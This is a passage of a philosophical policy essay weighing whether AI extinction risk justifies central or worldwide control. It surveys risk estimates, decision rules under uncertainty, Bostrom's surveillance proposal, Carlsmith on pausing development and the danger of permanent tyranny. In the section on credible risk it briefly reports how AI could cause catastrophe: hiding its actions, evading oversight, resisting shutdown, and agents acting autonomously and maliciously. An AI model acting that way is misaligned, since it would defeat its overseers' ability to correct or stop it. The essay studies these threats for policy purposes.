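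A narrower version of the charge is stronger. If a laboratory had a system that could kill everyone, and only its directors' judgement kept them from switching it on, they would be in much the same position as Gaus's general. A republican who objects to an unchecked world authority has to object to them too, even if they are careful and the danger is slight. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit say that where one person has the power to interfere with another, protections should make non-interference as probable as possible. It would be odd to demand that much protection against a government and none against a laboratory.

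A republican could answer that the general would have to launch his missiles on purpose, whereas the laboratory would kill people by accident. Bryan agrees that only intentional interference threatens freedom, so an earthquake does not dominate anyone. But Pettit's *Republicanism* extends intentional interference to conduct for which someone could be charged with negligence, and switching on a machine while knowing it might kill everyone fits that description. If an artificial system can have intentions, a superintelligence with its own objectives, of the kind Miotti fears, might also dominate people itself.

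A republican who treats non-domination as a constraint can still reject the catastrophe exception. Bryan's remedy for the general is global regulation, with power spread among national, transnational and international bodies. A similar arrangement for AI would satisfy more republicans than a single authority would. But Bryan admits that global regulation has a drawback by republicans' own standards. The more firmly global rules protect people from distant threats, the fewer decisions citizens can make and the less control they have over the institutions that protect them.

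## When nobody can give a reliable probability

A government can compare expected deaths with a threshold only if it knows roughly how likely extinction is, and people who study AI disagree wildly about that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist. Removing the whole danger would prevent fewer than 820,000 expected deaths by LeCun's estimate, which is below a threshold of 1 million, while removing just a hundredth of it would prevent about 82 million by Yampolskiy's.

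### Current estimates

The best-known figure comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, adds that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The question had no deadline. It also covered permanent disempowerment, so respondents might have given lower figures for extinction alone. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed those results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

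Newer forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The experts were asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which would mean at least 820 million deaths but not necessarily extinction. They answered once for a world where AI remains a capable assistant ("slow progress") and once for a world where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks ("rapid progress").

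Other groups have answered similar questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers the audience at a Harvard event, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people the institute brought together because they disagreed. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models.

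| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Much the same as the 2023 question | Median between 40% and 60% |
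| Experts worried about AI, among the 22 | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, among the 22 | The same | 0.12% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | The same as the 2023 question | Median 10% |

The estimates depend heavily on who gives them. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains most of the gap between its estimates and the researchers'. The language models' estimates vary far less than people's, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what humans have already written, so a minister who asked several chatbots might mistake their similar answers for a consensus.

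Public statements by individual researchers are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists several. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure therefore does not measure the risk under central control, while Irving's may already take the possibility of such control into account.

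Forecasters agree more about smaller disasters. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on past questions, gave 70%. A power to stop a product that could kill 50 people therefore doesn't depend on agreement about extinction. The estimates are least reliable for extinction-level risks, where governments would ask for the most power.

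### Are the numbers worth using?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes their claim that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Weather forecasters have physics and long records, and insurers can count plane crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction. Averaging many guesses doesn't help if they are all baseless. Grace and colleagues warn of signs that their own respondents are not accurate forecasters. Shendruk's article also shows how loosely people handle these figures. In it, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade" becomes an estimate for 2030 a few lines later.

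People usually judge forecasters by their records. This works for rain, where a few months of forecasts are enough to expose a bad forecaster. But distinguishing someone who correctly says 1% from someone who wrongly says 0.1% would take hundreds of similar cases. We don't have hundreds of superintelligences to observe, and if one killed everybody, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

Narayanan has since co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which reports a different kind of forecast. Its median expert expects AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030. This is consistent with his criticism because anyone can check the answer in 2030. The same panel later forecast catastrophes by 2100, and a good record on electricity would be only weak evidence that those forecasts are right.

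*The AI Risk Spectrum* replies that even subjective estimates matter for setting priorities. A stronger reply is that a government also assumes a number when it decides not to act. If the threshold for a licensing scheme is 1 million expected deaths, a government that rejects the scheme on those grounds is acting as if the scheme would lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.012 percentage points. *The Economics of p(doom)* makes the number explicit by asking how large a risk of doom a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. Governments that let the laboratories carry on have in effect accepted some risk, whether or not they have considered how much.

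That is a good answer to anyone who thinks doing nothing is the neutral choice, though it's less convincing against someone who refuses to infringe a constraint until others have justified doing so. Such a person needn't estimate that the risk is low, just as a juror who acquits for lack of evidence needn't think the defendant is probably innocent. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't favour the sceptics either, because if 10% is a hunch, so is 0.01%. Discarding both leaves the government with a wide range of possibilities rather than a low estimate.

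### Four rules for a range

Under deep uncertainty, no single probability for an outcome can be defended. For example, we have good reason to give a coin we know is fair a 50% chance of landing heads, but no reason to prefer that figure to 40% or 70% for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers often represent deep uncertainty by a set of probabilities. Each probability gives its own expected value for an option, so the option has a range of expected values, and we have no way to tell which one is correct.

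Suppose a licensing scheme would cut the risk of extinction by somewhere between 0.001 and 5 percentage points. These figures are invented, but the disagreement among the 22 forecasters could easily produce them if we treat their existential catastrophe as extinction. An optimist who puts the risk at 0.12% and expects licensing to do almost nothing might predict a fall to 0.119%, while a pessimist who puts it at 20% and expects licensing to remove a quarter of it would predict a fall to 15%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the scheme would prevent 82,000 expected deaths by the optimist's estimate and 410 million by the pessimist's, which puts the two estimates on opposite sides of the 1 million threshold.

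The optimist's low number depends as much on doubts about licensing as on doubts about the danger. Eliminating even the 0.12% risk that the sceptics accept would prevent 9.8 million expected deaths, so licensing would reach the threshold if it removed just over a tenth of that risk.

**One option is to require the low end of the range to reach the threshold.** The scheme fails this test, because 82,000 is less than 1 million. The rule suits someone who takes the constraint seriously, since it lets nobody dominate others based on a forecast that reasonable people reject. But it gives the most optimistic forecaster a veto. The less anyone knows about a danger, the lower the bottom of the range is likely to be, so the rule would tend to leave people unprotected against poorly understood dangers, and for a new technology it would be close to absolutism.

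**If the high estimate is enough,** the scheme passes easily, because 410 million is far above the threshold. But a government can nearly always find one alarming forecast, so the constraint would hardly protect anyone. A related rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy permits an option if it comes out better on even one of the probabilities. Under that rule, the government may introduce licensing on the pessimist's estimate or reject it on the optimist's, and some philosophers worry that in practice such a rule permits everything.

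One rule is to **choose the option with the least bad worst case**. If "worst case" means the worst possible outcome, the rule doesn't favor either option, because everyone might die with or without licensing. It is more useful to compare the worst *forecast* for each option. The pessimist expects 1.64 billion deaths without licensing and 1.23 billion with it. The second figure is still lower after adding 1 million to represent the constraint, so the rule favors licensing. The optimist's forecast doesn't affect the choice, however strong the evidence for it. The forecasts also leave out the risk that control ends in tyranny, which would be a bad worst case too.

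**Weight the two ends.** This looks like a sensible compromise. Let w be the weight on the high end, between 0 and 1. The scheme is permissible if

w × 410,000,000 + (1 − w) × 82,000 > 1,000,000.

Solving for w gives about 0.0022, so a weight of roughly 0.2% on the pessimist's forecast is enough. A government could trust the optimist more than 400 times as much as the pessimist and still be permitted to go ahead. Because the high end is so far above the threshold, the compromise gives almost the same result as letting the high end suffice. It is also unclear how to choose the weight. If it is the probability that the pessimist is right, someone has to estimate that probability, which raises the original problem again.

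The four rules disagree about licensing, but they all reject a single worldwide authority if its threshold is set at an invented 1 billion and it would reduce the risk by the same amount as licensing. Even the pessimist's estimate of 410 million is below that threshold, so no choice of weights would meet it. The authority would have to cut the risk by about 12 percentage points, which is over 60% of the total risk the pessimist estimates. Deep uncertainty therefore matters most for powers of moderate severity, where the threshold lies between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates.

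### Putting catastrophe first

Precautionary principles are meant for dangers whose probability science has not settled. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, quotes an influential version from the United Nations' Rio Declaration, under which states may not delay cost-effective environmental protection merely because science has not settled whether a threat of grave or permanent damage is real. This version doesn't determine which measures to take, and it was not written for measures that are themselves a serious wrong.

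Bartha and DesRoches, and later Steel and Bartha, propose an exact rule. They first set a harm threshold that separates catastrophes from ordinary losses. Let P(X) be the probability that option X leads to a catastrophe, and let U(X) be its expected value in every other respect. Option B is better than option A if

P(B) < P(A), or P(B) = P(A) and U(B) > U(A).

Avoiding catastrophe thus has absolute priority, and ordinary costs and benefits only break ties. The rule is convenient under deep uncertainty because a government needs to know only which option is less likely to end in catastrophe, not by how much. In the licensing example, the optimist and the pessimist disagree by a factor of 5,000 about how much licensing would reduce the risk, but they agree that it would, so the rule favours licensing. If a third forecaster made a reasonable case that licensing would *increase* the risk, for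 instance by driving developers into hiding, the rule would give no clear answer.

Stefánsson doubts that avoiding catastrophe can have absolute priority, and presents a trilemma. Suppose that during a pandemic a government decides that x patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most x − 1 patients, so the economic benefits of staying open can justify the risk. Then a maverick expert whom nobody much trusts predicts x patients, one more than the other experts' maximum. If avoiding catastrophe has absolute priority, no economic benefit, however large, can now justify staying open.

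The natural remedy is to make the threshold vague, so that one patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, but this makes the government's preferences circular. In a series of policies where each allows one more patient than the last and brings in more money, the government should prefer each policy to the one before it. By the end of the series the number of patients is plainly catastrophic, so the government should also prefer the first policy to the last. It could avoid the circle by saying that in the unclear cases it may choose neither of two neighbouring policies, but then it has no permissible choice when those are the only two available.

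Stefánsson grants for the sake of argument that extinction differs in kind from near-extinction, in which case it escapes this version of the trilemma. A similar problem then arises with probabilities. Before the Large Hadron Collider's test run in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy humanity, and some people went to court to stop it. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied that nature had already produced such collisions many times. The reply was good, but Stefánsson thinks nobody could have been absolutely certain of it. Any chance of extinction above zero would have required CERN to abandon the experiment, however useful.

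Ignoring probabilities below some tiny cut-off would allow the collider to run, but only until one more professor's dissent raised the estimate above the cut-off. If the cut-off is vague, the problem of circular choices returns. AI laboratories could release a series of models, each slightly more profitable and slightly more dangerous than the last. The government would approve every step and then find that it should have stopped at the first model.

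This is a serious problem for regulating AI one model at a time. It matters less for the choice between controlling AI and leaving it alone, since even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is much too large to dismiss in the way we dismiss fears about particle colliders. Stefánsson also accepts that the rule may work better in practice than calculations with made-up probabilities. Bartha and DesRoches make that point too, but their main defence is that the rule accurately describes how people reason when they take precautions.

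A republican has a different reason to reject it. If domination counts as an ordinary loss, then any reduction in the risk of extinction, even one in a trillion, justifies any amount of domination. This gives preventing catastrophe the same absolute priority that absolutism gives the constraint, so someone who finds one view too rigid should probably find the other too rigid as well.

### What makes a risk credible

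Supporters of central control usually avoid these difficulties by calling the risk "credible". The word is useful, but it is seldom clear what makes a risk credible.

One possible test is whether experts believe in the danger. Half the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a probability of at least 5%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

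But experts' answers may depend on how the question is asked. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers about what worried them most, and existential threat was not their main concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the AI Impacts survey frames its question about extinction. Who counts as an expert is also debatable. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts are highly skilled at machine learning but have had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so they may not have thought much about how the systems they know how to build could escape control.

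A better test is based on the reasons behind the warnings. A risk is credible if someone can describe how the disaster would happen, if there is evidence for some of the steps, and if no known fact rules out the rest. The collider risk fails this test because high-energy collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years without destroying the Earth. There is no such reassurance about superintelligence, because it has no precedent in nature.

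The evidence for the steps is incomplete. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The evidence is also changing quickly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that within a year the leading systems had made large advances in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research, so conclusions about current systems may not apply to next year's.

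In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen traces the disagreement to how much proof people demand. Some want direct evidence of catastrophe, while others, including Nielsen, are willing to act on simple models and plausible arguments. Nielsen compares the situation with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed in the 1980s and 1990s. AI safety researchers may not have that long, and better models may not settle the question anyway, since a superintelligence could do things that less intelligent beings cannot predict.

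The risk from AI is credible by this test, but that isn't enough to justify central control. A credible risk can be small, and a government that wants to override a constraint has to show that control would reduce the risk enough to justify overriding it. Nielsen concludes that people who build advanced AI have a moral obligation to investigate the danger seriously. A fairly sketchy account of the danger is enough to justify that obligation, because investigating hardly wrongs anyone, but it would be a very poor basis for an authority that nobody could remove. The evidence a government needs should therefore grow with the seriousness of the wrong it proposes to do, as the threshold does.

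### Who has to prove what

If neither side can produce a reliable number, the outcome may depend on who has to produce one.

There is a strong case for putting the burden of proof on those who would infringe the constraint. Nobody can prove that a new technology will never kill everyone, so if laboratories had to prove it, central control would win by default and the constraint would have little effect. Courts put the burden on the prosecution because the state is powerful and the defendant may be innocent, and a government seeking control of AI would also be powerful and might also be wrong. It would probably have secret evidence that the public could not examine, and some of its officials would want the power for its own sake. If it had only to show that extinction was possible, it could commission a few frightening reports and then cite the resulting disagreement as evidence of deep uncertainty.

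The case for putting the burden on those who run the risk is at least as strong. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, partly because they know most about it and partly because they make money from it. Both reasons apply to AI companies, and the people they endanger, unlike patients, haven't agreed to the risk. Demanding proof of danger is reasonable when society can learn from small accidents, but the only conclusive proof of an extinction risk would be the extinction itself. Nielsen says that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of innovations, but doubts that institutions could keep up with superintelligence. Experts can also be wrong when they confidently call a danger impossible. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

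Each case supports a separate burden of proof. A company that wants to train a dangerous system should have to show that the system is safe enough, and a government that wants unchecked power should have to show that it needs that power. If the company cannot show this, an accountable regulator can stop the project without anyone holding unchecked power. OpenAI's leaders accepted something like the burden on companies when they proposed capability thresholds.

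The two burdens conflict only if a company can't show that its system is safe and no accountable body can stop it. An objector will then say that the government must still prove its case, and a defender of centralized control will say that there is no time. The defender is right that waiting for proof could be fatal. But a government can often test whether gentler measures would work by trying court orders, inspections and limits on chips while there is still time, so it has no excuse for failing to show that they wouldn't. It can't fairly be asked to prove the exact probability of extinction, because nobody knows it.

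Someone also has to decide whether the government has met its burden of proof. If the officials who would hold the power decide this, the requirement doesn't protect anyone. A court or legislature could decide instead, and could ask why the previous, milder measure failed without needing a precise probability of extinction.

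## Whether central control prevents extinction or brings permanent tyranny

The exception for catastrophe never covers an infringement that is useless or unnecessary. Janik may kill the bystander only because removing the detonator will stop the bombs and nothing gentler would. Killing the bystander would be wrong if the bombs would go off anyway or if Janik could stop them by cutting a wire. Central control of AI has to pass the same two tests. It must make extinction less likely overall, after counting any dangers it creates, and it must achieve much more than less dominating measures would.

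### The vulnerable world argument

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that only very strong control would be enough to prevent catastrophe. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The paper's main example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, but nobody knew that when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

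Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.23 billion of today's 8.2 billion people), or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He set this threshold below extinction because he wanted a level at which the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic control.

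Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. The first is to stop inventing things, which he thinks is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours avoiding a few especially dangerous lines of research. The second is to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. This would help little if one person is enough to cause it, and he guesses that halving the number would cut the risk from easy-to-use weapons by only 5% or 10%. The third is policing that catches almost anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction, and the fourth is global governance that can make every state comply.

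Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag around the neck that continuously records video and sound, AI detects suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it finds. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom adds that the world might have to build it before any danger appeared, because a recipe for mass destruction could spread online within days.

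He calls his argument a "pro tanto" reason to build it, meaning a reason that can be outweighed, and doesn't conclude that anyone should. The argument's strength, he says, depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never let anyone try an alternative. Even an unused system would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", although requiring several independent bodies to consent before it could operate might reduce the risk.

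The argument supports total surveillance less strongly for AI than it appears to. The neck tags are meant for dangers that any individual could unleash. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in a different category, where a few powerful actors have incentives to do something disastrous. A leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless. That problem calls for governance between states, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could make their conflicts worse. The case for watching everyone would apply to AI only if people could build a superintelligence with ordinary computers.

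Bostrom also makes his case for a general defence against unforeseen inventions. People have foreseen the danger of superintelligence, and he accepts that targeted measures can partly protect against particular technologies. So even someone who believes his hypothesis has to show that a worldwide authority over AI is necessary.

### Control that adds to the danger

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably make catastrophe more likely. One reason is that a government with the power to prevent a disaster may not use it. Governments can already tax pollution and traffic congestion, yet most subsidize fossil fuels and farming because small, organized groups benefit. A world government would face the same kind of lobbying, but the cost of each subsidy would be spread over billions more people, and fewer people could keep track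 of it.

Tabarrok also expects that, to stay in power, such a government would crush dissent, find scapegoats and block any new technology that might create rivals. He points out that states caused the events closest to Bostrom's 15% threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of their own people. These cases show that governments can kill on this scale, but they are poor evidence of how often a body with power over AI chips would do so.

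Tabarrok's most relevant point for AI is that a surveillance state would want dangerous technology for itself. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep some nuclear weapons, and his panopticon needs AI to watch everyone on Earth. The authority would therefore have a reason to keep improving its AI, with no competitor to object. But an authority could use software that classifies video while forbidding superintelligence, so the worry applies much more to an authority that builds advanced AI than to one that only bans it.

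Tabarrok's remedy is faster progress, because technology produces antidotes as well as dangers. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could stop an engineered disease without putting cameras in people's homes. If every dangerous invention has at least one antidote, developing many technologies at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives in time. However, people have to manufacture and distribute an antidote as well as discover it. The antidote to a dangerous superintelligence would presumably be a method for making such systems safe, which would not help if one careless developer ignored it. Tabarrok accepts that moderate policing of the riskiest technologies could help, but he expects governments that regulate AI to favour military projects and large companies.

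The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He claims that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of those who would destroy civilization, so tighter control could lead to more radicals and then to still tighter control.

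A novel is weak evidence for this, and most people who build advanced AI today want money, fame or scientific progress, not revenge. But one embittered engineer inside the authority's own laboratory could do enormous harm. Ćirković proposes mapping dangerous technologies in advance and deradicalizing people, as additions to Bostrom's proposals. He accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

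These objections mean that defenders of central control have to estimate its net effect on extinction risk, but they don't show that central control would fail. If an authority removed 4 percentage points of extinction risk by stopping reckless developers and added 1 point through its own secret AI programme, the net reduction would be only 3 points.

### Why algorithms are hard to police

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraining AI development and is unusually frank about the difficulties. Carlsmith starts from the point that making AI safe takes time. Some people accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down but still oppose doing so, and Carlsmith says that if survival does require slowing down, their plan is to die.

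Computing power is the easiest thing to restrain, because advanced chips come from a few companies and large data centres are hard to hide. But developers also keep finding better algorithms, which let them get the same performance from fewer chips. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose the leading developer pauses while a hidden project with a fraction f of its computing power carries on. If the requirement halves every h months, the hidden project catches up after

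h × log₂(1/f) months.

| Hidden project's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

A pause would probably slow the hidden project too, because researchers need chips for experiments and would have fewer colleagues to learn from. But AI systems now do some of the research, which could make progress faster than it was in 2024.

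Inspectors can look for a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether a small team in another country is developing better training methods. Carlsmith compares this with the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, which ran for years in violation of an international convention that had no effective means of verification. To be confident of catching every such team, an authority would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself". Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could use controls on chips to prevent world-ending systems for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

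A few years of control would prevent extinction only if people used them to make AI safer. Waiting also does harm if a safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith assumes that people have on average a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that civilization has a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that is quite achievable for the first few years, though maybe not for decades.

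### From stopping AI to approving it

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting" (halting development) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Within one country, a regulator can do both without gaining much power over AI itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build any, and several manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could likewise review each company's safety evidence, keep its trade secrets confidential and let it proceed.

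This is much harder between rival countries. To judge whether an American system was safe, an international body might need to see how it worked, and the United States would suspect that some of the body's staff were passing the details to China. China would have the same worry about its own systems. Leaked algorithms could also help the hidden projects the agreement was meant to prevent.

One solution is for all the countries to share their algorithms, which would remove the leader's advantage and could bring everyone into a joint project. Another is for one country or coalition to become powerful enough, perhaps by using AI for military purposes, to impose limits on its rivals without giving them a say. Either solution puts much more power in one place. A body that can only forbid AI development avoids this problem, but Carlsmith doubts that a total halt could last for decades and thinks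 governments are less likely to adopt a halt with no plan for lifting it.

Carlsmith's analysis gives a reason to expect that an authority that at first only forbids superintelligence will later build it too, and an authority that does both is the kind most open to the non-domination objection. Anyone who defends a ban as less dominating should therefore explain how it would work once a developer claimed to have a safe system.

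### Less dominating means

Whether the world needs an enforcer depends partly on what rival countries want. Carlsmith shows that the AI race, often described as a prisoner's dilemma, may not be one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, your country has a reason to race too. If the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which few prizes would justify. Both countries could then go slowly without an enforcer, as long as each trusted the other to do the same. This could fail if a leader didn't believe in the danger and raced anyway.

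Countries that lack this trust might rely on deterrence. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects if they went too far. This needs no central authority and could develop out of existing rivalries, but Carlsmith thinks it looks dangerously unstable, partly because it would stop working if one side learned to defend itself.

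Fear could also lead to something worse than sabotage. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals who saw American AI as a severe enough threat might take extreme preventive action, even if AI could never give the United States the dominance they feared. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Their warning also counts against central control by one country, because rivals would fear an American monopoly on superintelligence.

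A third possibility is for countries to agree to verified limits on AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out measures that would let governments halt dangerous AI development together. Carlsmith mentions tools such as chips that report their location and meters that measure how much computing a customer uses. Countries could also build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each could destroy the others' if the agreement broke down. Such an agreement would appeal to a republican because no party to it could act with impunity. But it would not give citizens control over their own government, so each country would still need courts and elections to check its regulator.

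The standard reply is that all these measures fail if the technology spreads. Deterrence works on a few governments that can see and threaten one another, but not on thousands of groups that nobody can find, some of which may be willing to die. A treaty between two great powers doesn't bind a third country that can do the same work with a hundredth of the chips. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to control such a technology to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

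The reply is right about spread, but it supports only control over chips, which falls well short of a worldwide authority. Even that control could become oppressive. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* rejects the comparison with uranium, which has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity. The essay points out that governments can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity, whereas AI chips are general-purpose computers with countless legitimate uses. Its author, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The essay still supports some export controls and requirements for chip sellers to know their customers.

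A defender of a worldwide authority therefore has to show how much it would add to these measures. Suppose verified limits on chips would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 7%, and a worldwide authority would cut it to 6%. The authority would remove only one more percentage point of risk, or 82 million expected deaths, which is far below its hypothetical threshold of 1 billion. The case for it would be much stronger if verified limits were bound to collapse within a few years and the authority were not.

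### Permanent tyranny as a second catastrophe

So far, the argument has counted only extinction as a catastrophe. But central control might itself cause a catastrophe if it led to an unaccountable regime that nobody inside or outside could remove.

The economist Bryan Caplan has long argued that people underrate the danger of lasting totalitarianism. In a 2008 Econlib post, he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also warned that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to a greater one.

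Caplan reasons from how past totalitarian regimes ended. As 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes his argument, some lost wars, and others softened when a leader died and the successors could see that people in freer countries lived better. A single world government would have no foreign army to defeat it and no freer country for its leaders to compare it with. Surveillance and lie detection could keep doubters out of office, and longer lifespans could delay succession. Caplan also notes that fascists and communists both claimed that the world faced a grave danger which only great sacrifices could avert, and leaders of a campaign against extinction could easily make the same claim.

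80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, thinks the risk of a truly perpetual regime is much lower than Caplan's 5%, and that more global cooperation might help with catastrophic risks. Both risk estimates are guesses. Caplan's covers a thousand years of ordinary politics, so the risk could be higher and arrive much sooner if governments deliberately set up a world authority with power over AI.

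*Draconian measures* applies the worry to AI. Whoever controlled the world's computing supply would be very powerful, and setting up that control while democracies are weakening would make it easier for politicians to use it to stay in office for good. The essay warns that people might suffer so much under such a regime that extinction would have been better. It criticizes advocates of a slowdown for assuming that the only downside is a delay in the benefits of AI.

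Permanent tyranny would exceed most catastrophe thresholds. If living under it were only a tenth as bad as dying, imposing it on 8.2 billion people would be as bad as 820 million deaths, before counting anyone born later. A measure that raised the probability of such tyranny by 5 percentage points would cause expected harm equal to 41 million deaths, far above the hypothetical licensing threshold of 1 million deaths.

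To compare the two catastrophes, suppose that without central control there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of permanent tyranny. Central control would cut the first to 6% and raise the second to 7%. These figures are invented, and they assume that the two outcomes can't both happen. Let the badness of extinction be 1 and the badness of permanent tyranny be t. The expected badness is then

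without control: 0.10 + 0.02t

with control: 0.06 + 0.07t

Control is worse overall if 0.05t > 0.04, which means that permanent tyranny is more than 80% as bad as extinction (t > 0.8). Someone who thinks it is half as bad should favour control, and someone who thinks the two are equally bad should oppose it.

This result depends only on how much central control would change the two risks. The critical value of t is the reduction in extinction risk divided by the increase in tyranny risk, so it depends heavily on the size of that increase.

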